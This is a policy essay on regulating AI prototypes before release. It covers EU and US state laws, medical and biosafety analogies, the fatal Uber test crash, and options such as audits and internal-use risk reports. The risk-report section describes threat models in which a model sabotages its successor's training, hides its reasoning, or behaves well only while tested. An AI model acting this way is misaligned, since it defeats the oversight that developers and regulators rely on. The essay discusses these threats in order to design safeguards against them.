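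On paper, Article 2(6) leaves little room for this, because a system with a second purpose loses the exemption. But the exemption also covers a research system's output, so a laboratory might use an exempt model to produce training data for a commercial one. The commercial model would have to comply once released, but nobody would have had to check the system that produced its data. Article 2(8) leaves more room, because it explicitly protects commercial development and lets a company decide how long development lasts.

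Both complaints can be right because universities and companies rely on the exemptions at different times. Academics usually want to publish early, and risk losing protection when they do. A company that can keep a model private has less reason to publish, and can argue that its work is still in development. Wernick and Meding suggest giving research institutions the lighter treatment that the Act offers small businesses, and stating clearly when academic publication triggers the Act's duties. These changes would help universities without necessarily helping companies, but they would not address internal use.

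### Laws based on capability and size

A legislator can avoid some of these arguments by regulating models according to their capability. Since nobody can measure capability in general, the laws mostly use training computation as a substitute. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ and add a revenue test.

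| | EU rules for systemic-risk models | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Annual revenue | No minimum | More than $500 million for the main duties | More than $500 million |
| Central duty | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework |
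| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

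The penalties differ a great deal for a large company. With €10 billion in turnover, the European maximum would be €300 million.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties apply whether or not a developer signs. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to continue only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also consider whether a model could automate AI research and report how they have used it to develop other models. The Code therefore covers some internal use of a model that the company later releases. Whether it covers a model that never leaves the company depends on how the dispute over Recital 97 is resolved. The European Parliament notes that following the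 Code, unlike following an official standard, doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

As Pistillo points out, SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of this risk to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also protects employees who report such dangers.

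Release still matters under SB 53, because a developer has to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model. Making a model available to a third party counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could therefore give a model to outside testers without having to publish the report. This exception makes sense for safety testing, but it again requires someone to decide what an early release is for.

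New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it exempted universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the bill much closer to California's law, then signed it that December. The final law kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and created an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies.

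Compute thresholds are easier to apply than a test of purpose, but they leave out many models that can do harm. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights and about 15.6 trillion tokens of training text, took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the European threshold but under the American ones. The language model behind DeepSeek's R1 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, below all three, although R1 gave unsafe answers to most jailbreak attempts when tested without its external filter. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but the state laws include no equivalent power to add individual models. None of the thresholds would cover a companion chatbot for teenagers that ran on a modest model. Product liability, which a judge let Megan Garcia pursue against Character.AI, can apply to such an app only after someone has been hurt.

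The revenue test spares small companies a good deal of paperwork, but it creates a different gap, because a secretive developer may have little revenue. SB 53's duties on internal use apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates. A company such as Safe Superintelligence, which plans to release nothing before a superintelligence, could exceed the compute threshold without any sales. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to give the state an assessment of the risks from its internal use.

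### Federal pressure on the state laws

The state laws also face opposition from the federal government. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

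The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a national standard that would override conflicting state laws, and the White House published its recommendations in March 2026. Overriding a state statute takes an act of Congress or a successful court challenge, so the executive order doesn't excuse developers from complying with SB 53. A national standard could replace the state rules with equivalent duties, or it could remove the duty to report on internal use without replacing it.

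## Forms of oversight for prototypes

Regulators could draw on existing rules from other fields to oversee unreleased AI. Medicine, biology and road transport all have rules for experimental work before anyone sells a product, and Stix and colleagues found more examples in pesticides, nuclear reactors and experimental aircraft. The rules differ mainly in what triggers them and who can stop the work.

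### How medicine and biology oversee research

In AI, calling something research usually brings lighter rules, but in American medicine it brings stricter ones. A national commission distinguished research from medical practice in *The Belmont Report* (1979). The commission followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers denied poor Black men effective treatment for syphilis to keep observing the disease.

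The commission defined practice as treatment designed solely to help a particular patient, with a reasonable expectation of success, and research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and add to general knowledge. Because the two often happen together, the commission said that any activity with an element of research should go through review. Reviewers weigh the risks against the benefits, check that subjects are chosen fairly, and make sure that people take part voluntarily and understand what they are agreeing to.

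The research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers only activities that have no other purpose, so mixed activities get the stricter treatment there too. A company that opens a chatbot to the public partly to learn from its users would be doing research by the commission's definition and supplying a product under the Act. But US research rules mainly apply to studies that the federal government funds or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, so they don't cover most chatbot trials.

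The rules for experimental medical devices allow research but not ordinary sale. Under *Investigational Device Exemptions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, a company may supply an unapproved device for a study. If the device could seriously harm participants, the company needs approval from the FDA and an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on people. A lower-risk study needs only the IRB's approval. According to the FDA's *IDE Approval Process*, an application to the FDA counts as approved after 30 days unless the agency tells the company otherwise.

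An investigational medical device carries a warning label, as ChatGPT's "research preview" did, but the law also restricts the company developing the device in ways that did not apply to ChatGPT. The company may give the device only to qualified investigators. It may not promote the device, claim that it is safe or effective, or charge more than necessary to recover costs.

Biosafety precautions depend on the hazard of the work, whatever its purpose. Laboratories use four levels of containment and, according to Lab Manager, choose the level through a risk assessment. The same organism can need different levels depending on the procedure, volume and concentration. The main American manual, the CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, is advisory. However, the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) states that separate guidelines bind every institution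 that receives money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for research on recombinant or synthetic genetic material. Some experiments, such as deliberately giving certain microbes resistance to drugs, need approval from both the NIH and a local biosafety committee before they start.

An AI version of biosafety levels would set precautions according to what a model can do and what its developer lets it do. A model that answers questions on an isolated machine might need few precautions, while the same model with internet access and permission to edit the company's training code would need many more. Levels would be harder to assign in AI because biologists usually know a familiar organism's dangers before they choose a level, but a developer may have to run a new model to discover what it can do. They would also be harder to enforce, because the NIH enforces its guidelines through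 its grants, and the leading AI companies don't depend on government grants.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

A self-driving car is harder to contain than a microbe because its developers eventually have to test it among people who never agreed to take part. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, when an Uber test vehicle struck and killed her, as KPBS (2019) reported. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

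| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | It switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and ignores her earlier positions after each switch |
| 1.2 | It determines that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up from her phone |
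| 0.2 | The suppression ends, but the system doesn't brake hard because it can no longer prevent the crash |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The car had been traveling at 45 mph. A car braking at 0.71 g, the hardest the system allowed, stops from that speed in about 95 feet once the brakes are fully on. The car had plenty of room to stop when its sensors first detected the woman, but its software couldn't predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.

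Uber had added the one-second delay so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake violently, and it relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. Engineers had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because Volvo's radar might interfere with Uber's. In late 2017 the company cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which let it run more cars. The operator had driven the route 73 times before, and on the night of the crash she was streaming a television show.

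The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It said the contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. But jaywalkers were a foreseeable hazard, since Uber's cars had covered the route about 50,000 times and its training prepared operators for them. When Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her.

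The containment and timing assumptions both failed in Tempe, where a system still in development killed a member of the public. Arizona had not reviewed the testing, because it let companies test without an application as long as someone was in the car. California had required permits since 2014, with conditions that included operator training and earlier tests in controlled settings.

Pennsylvania introduced its own process after the crash. Developers who want to test above 25 mph must use a second operator or give a single operator enhanced training. The process is voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state applied, and each had to supply more information before getting a permit.

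A reviewer who asked Uber how it would keep a lone operator attentive would have found the weakness that mattered in the crash. A permit requirement might still not have saved Herzberg, and the NTSB noted that nobody had comprehensively studied whether state rules work. California's requirement to report how often the automated system disengages may even make testing less safe, because a developer can improve its figures by leaving the system in control in riskier situations. The NTSB still recommended that Arizona require developers to submit a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts evaluate it before granting a permit.

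### Five options for AI

A permit for road tests is fairly easy to design because the hazard is visible and the car has to use a public road. Most AI prototypes run on private computers, so a rule needs some other trigger:

| Form of oversight | Trigger | Who decides | What it might have caught | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | A planned paper or release of weights | The laboratory or an outside panel | LLaMA's weights going to applicants whom Meta couldn't control | Slower, more secretive science |
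| Ethics review | A trial on people | An independent committee | Bing's tests on unaware users in India | Paperwork for harmless trials |
| Government testing | A planned release | The company, unless the law gives an agency a veto | Dangerous hacking ability | Delay and access to company secrets |
| Internal audit | The company's audit plan | The board, on the auditors' advice | The missing sycophancy test for GPT-4o | Specialist staff and friction with developers |
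| Internal-use risk report | Staff use of a riskier model | The company, with a regulator reading the report | Mythos Preview's abilities, before its announcement | Repeated evaluations |

### Review before publication

The best-known example of a developer choosing to release its own model in stages is OpenAI's GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and released the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It withheld the largest, with 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released the intermediate versions in May and August and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

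OpenAI and its partners used the nine months to study misuse and ways to detect machine-written text. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the largest model's output a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version that OpenAI released in August. By this measure, releasing the largest model after the August version added little risk of deception.

The delay was less effective as a barrier. In August, two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy of the largest model, built with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI had withheld the model for about six months, but the graduates could work from the description it had published on the first day. The absence of serious misuse is also hard to interpret, since the caution may have helped or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous.

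Review at the prototype stage is limited because nobody can reliably foresee the uses of a general method. David Collingridge described this dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is expensive and difficult. The Air Force's use of MuZero is a good example.

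For early control, Collingridge recommended decisions that people can easily reverse and methods that expose mistakes quickly. A staged release follows this advice until the developer releases the last set of weights. Offering a model through an API follows it for longer because the developer can still withdraw access, but neither approach helps control a technique that has already been published.

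Publication review could also increase secrecy by giving companies a respectable excuse to withhold commercially valuable papers. It could delay safety methods too, which other developers can adopt only if they know about them. An outside panel could reduce both problems if it could object only to specific hazards, such as help with biological weapons, and had a deadline like the FDA's 30 days. A month would matter little to a method that takes years to reach products, but it would noticeably delay one that reaches them as quickly as Anthropic's classifiers did.

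### Ethics review of trials on users

Companies constantly experiment on their users, and few of these experiments would reach an ethics committee. In January 2012 Facebook changed the mix of emotional posts that 689,003 people saw for a week, to see whether their own posts would change. Researchers at Cornell University helped with the study, but the university's review board decided it didn't need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data.

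A committee would have had obvious questions about Microsoft's tests in India, such as how the company would tell people about the experiment and who would read their complaints. For the GPT-4o update, a committee might have asked what would happen to a distressed user whom the model flattered, which OpenAI's comparison of user ratings was not designed to measure.

An ethics committee needs the power to refuse a study. In 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum to test whether they changed people's minds. Some comments were written as if by invented people, including a trauma counselor. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible, but its advice wasn't binding, and the forum's members learned of the study only afterwards.

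University researchers complain, with some reason, that most of this oversight falls on them. A doctoral student who wants to show a chatbot to 50 volunteers may need approval, while a company can change a chatbot for millions of people without asking anyone. More rules for universities would make this imbalance worse. A fairer rule would depend on the number of people exposed and the possible harm, whoever runs the trial.

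The device rules could serve as a model. They exempt preference tests of products already on the market if the tests aren't meant to establish safety and don't put anyone at risk. Under similar rules for AI, a company could test the color of a button without approval, but would need approval to test a new personality on people who might rely on it in a crisis.

Herzberg's death shows a gap in ethics review, which protects the subjects of a study but not bystanders like her. Someone who received a fraudulent message written by a test model would also be a bystander, so consent from users can't replace a check on risks to everyone else.

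### Government testing before release

In May 2026, AI developers agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, test models before release. A government tester can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that a company's staff may lack. It can also compare models from competitors that would not show them to each other.

This kind of testing works best for abilities that an expert can measure in a few weeks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed a framework for such tests in August, weeks after rogue AI agents breached companies. A hacking test would not have revealed GPT-4o's flattery, or the dependence that Megan Garcia alleged in her lawsuit against Character.AI. Such testing also comes too late for risks from internal use.

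The arrangement is voluntary, so the company decides whether to release. This is the biggest difference from the device rules, under which a risky study can't begin without approval. A voluntary scheme is quicker to set up and easier to change, but a company competing closely with others has the strongest reason to skip a test when the result matters most.

PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) raises doubts about the center's independence. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office. This arrangement does not necessarily change any test results, but an administration that wants American companies to stay ahead might not welcome unfavorable ones.

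Government testing can also make AI development more secretive. As of September, the White House had not published its testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge what a pass meant. Hiding the test questions makes sense, since a developer could train on them and an attacker could learn from them. Those reasons don't apply to the list of abilities tested, the standard for passing, or what happens after a failure.

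METR compares dangerous abilities in companies' AI systems to newly found software flaws, which a researcher can disclose responsibly without announcing them at once. It thinks testing before release is probably necessary, but objects to relying on a few chosen organizations that work in private. It also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, who could reveal that a company had ignored its own policy.

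### Internal audit

An internal auditor checks whether a company's safety rules work in practice and reports directly to the board, so the managers being audited can't easily suppress the findings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes audits at several levels. A model-level audit checks dangerous abilities and safeguards directly, but it needs scarce specialists, and its results go out of date quickly as models and jailbreaks change. A system-level audit covers access controls, logs and the protection of model weights. A governance-level audit covers who can approve, delay or stop a release. It is the cheapest and stays valid longest, because lines of authority change more slowly than models.

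Gomez and colleagues cite figures showing that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit of models would cover only about one release in three. But yearly audits may be enough for governance. In early 2025, for example, an auditor could have compared OpenAI's published rules against sycophancy with its release tests and found that no test checked whether models followed them. An auditor at Microsoft could have checked whether every model that needed the joint safety board's approval had received it.

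The Uber case is an even better argument for audit, because the company already had the evidence, from cameras in its cars that filmed the operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. But supervisors checked the videos infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed the videos of the operator in the crash. An auditor could have discovered how infrequently the videos were checked without knowing anything about neural networks.

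American companies have promised more auditing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an agreement on September 29, 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31 and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

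Outside auditors are more independent, but each one given access to technical secrets could leak them. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed arrangement, where an internal chief auditor controls access and brings in outside specialists. Either way, the public has to trust the board to act on the auditors' findings. Auditors might at least have told OpenAI's directors about the Bing tests in India, which Altman reportedly didn't mention to them.

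### Risk reports when a stronger model enters internal use

California and New York set no minimum standard for how developers manage the risks of internal use. Delaney and colleagues propose what companies' reports on these risks should contain and when a company should write a new one. They want each report to include a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe.

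The safety case has to address two threats. A model might do harm on its own initiative, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor, or an insider might misuse, steal or tamper with it. For each threat, the company examines means, motive and opportunity, as a detective would with a suspect:

| | The model acts on its own | An insider misuses or steals it |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Can it hack, do AI research or hide its reasoning? | How much more harm could someone do with it than with a public model? |
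| Motive | Does it misbehave in tests where it seems to be unwatched? | Do staff vetting or past security violations give cause for concern? |
| Opportunity | Which systems can it reach, and who monitors it? | Who has access, and would the logs reveal misuse? |

A company could argue that a weak model lacks the means to cause a catastrophe, but that argument fails as models improve. Arguments that a model lacks the opportunity depend on controls that can break, so the company should keep testing those controls by attacking them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, although it is the hardest to measure because a model may behave well only while it is being tested.

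To decide whether to report, a company works through these questions:

1. Is the internal system riskier than anything the company has released? It could be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have been through a new kind of training that makes its aims harder to check.
2. If so, does it undermine the last safety case? The company then has 14 days to send the regulator an update, which covers everything if the old case has largely failed and only the changed parts otherwise.
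3. If not, have three months passed since the last report? A routine report then covers small changes that may have added up.

If the 14-day reporting deadline had started when Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, a regulator would have had the report by March 10, four weeks before the public announcement. With only a quarterly deadline, the report could have arrived after the announcement.

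Even so, employees could have used the model for two weeks before the regulator heard about it, and the company would only have to report the model, not get permission to use it. To prevent harm in those two weeks, a company would still need its own check before use begins, like Anthropic's 24-hour review.

The standard of comparison is also open to question. Delaney and colleagues say that internal use need not be risk-free, as long as it isn't meaningfully riskier than publicly available AI and other tools. This keeps the report focused on what is new. But if companies keep releasing more dangerous models, the baseline for acceptable risk rises too, and a model that would have been unacceptable two years earlier can pass.

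Frequent reports could slow safety research, which often needs models that trigger a report, such as helpful-only versions or models deliberately trained to misbehave. The proposal limits this burden by letting companies reuse recent evaluations, write less when little has changed, and continue their work while they write. Making researchers wait for approval would slow their work much more.

Delaney and colleagues would put details of staff vetting and monitoring in a confidential annex for the regulator, because a malicious employee could use them as a guide. To make the rest of the report more trustworthy, they want it to include the best arguments against its own conclusion and explain any missing evidence. METR gave a similar explanation for GPT-5, saying it had skipped certain sabotage tests because the model's limited abilities as an agent made them unnecessary.

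### Matching oversight to techniques, artifacts, systems and uses

Reports and audits work for a model that a known company is running. They can't do much about a method that anyone can read, so the choice of oversight depends on what is moving from research into use:

| Object | Feasible oversight | When control weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | A decision before publication, then checks on the systems that use it | Once a full description is public |
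| Artifact | Staged release, vetted recipients, or an API instead of weights | Once outsiders have a copy |
| System | Tests before staff or public use, monitoring, audits and permits | Once people run it outside the operator's control |
| Use | Ethics review, licences and rules for each industry | When nobody reports the use or no regulator has authority over it |

Broad review of techniques before publication is rarely worthwhile, because reviewers can't foresee most uses and a ban would also keep the techniques from safety researchers. An exception makes sense for methods that pose a specific and severe danger, such as the cryptographic attacks that OpenAI and Anthropic withheld in 2026. The best time to review an artifact is just before the weights leave the developer's computers, which is the last chance to change the decision to release them.

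Systems offer the most opportunities for oversight because somebody has to run them. An inspector can test what a system does regardless of whether its makers call it research. Precautions can also increase in stages, as they do in biology, from a quick check for a small experiment to a full safety case before a powerful model gets access to critical systems.

Overseeing how a prototype is used covers people who build on someone else's published work, but it requires a regulator that knows the field. The FDA can judge a trial on patients, and a state transport department can judge a road test. No US agency has to approve a companion chatbot before teenagers use it.
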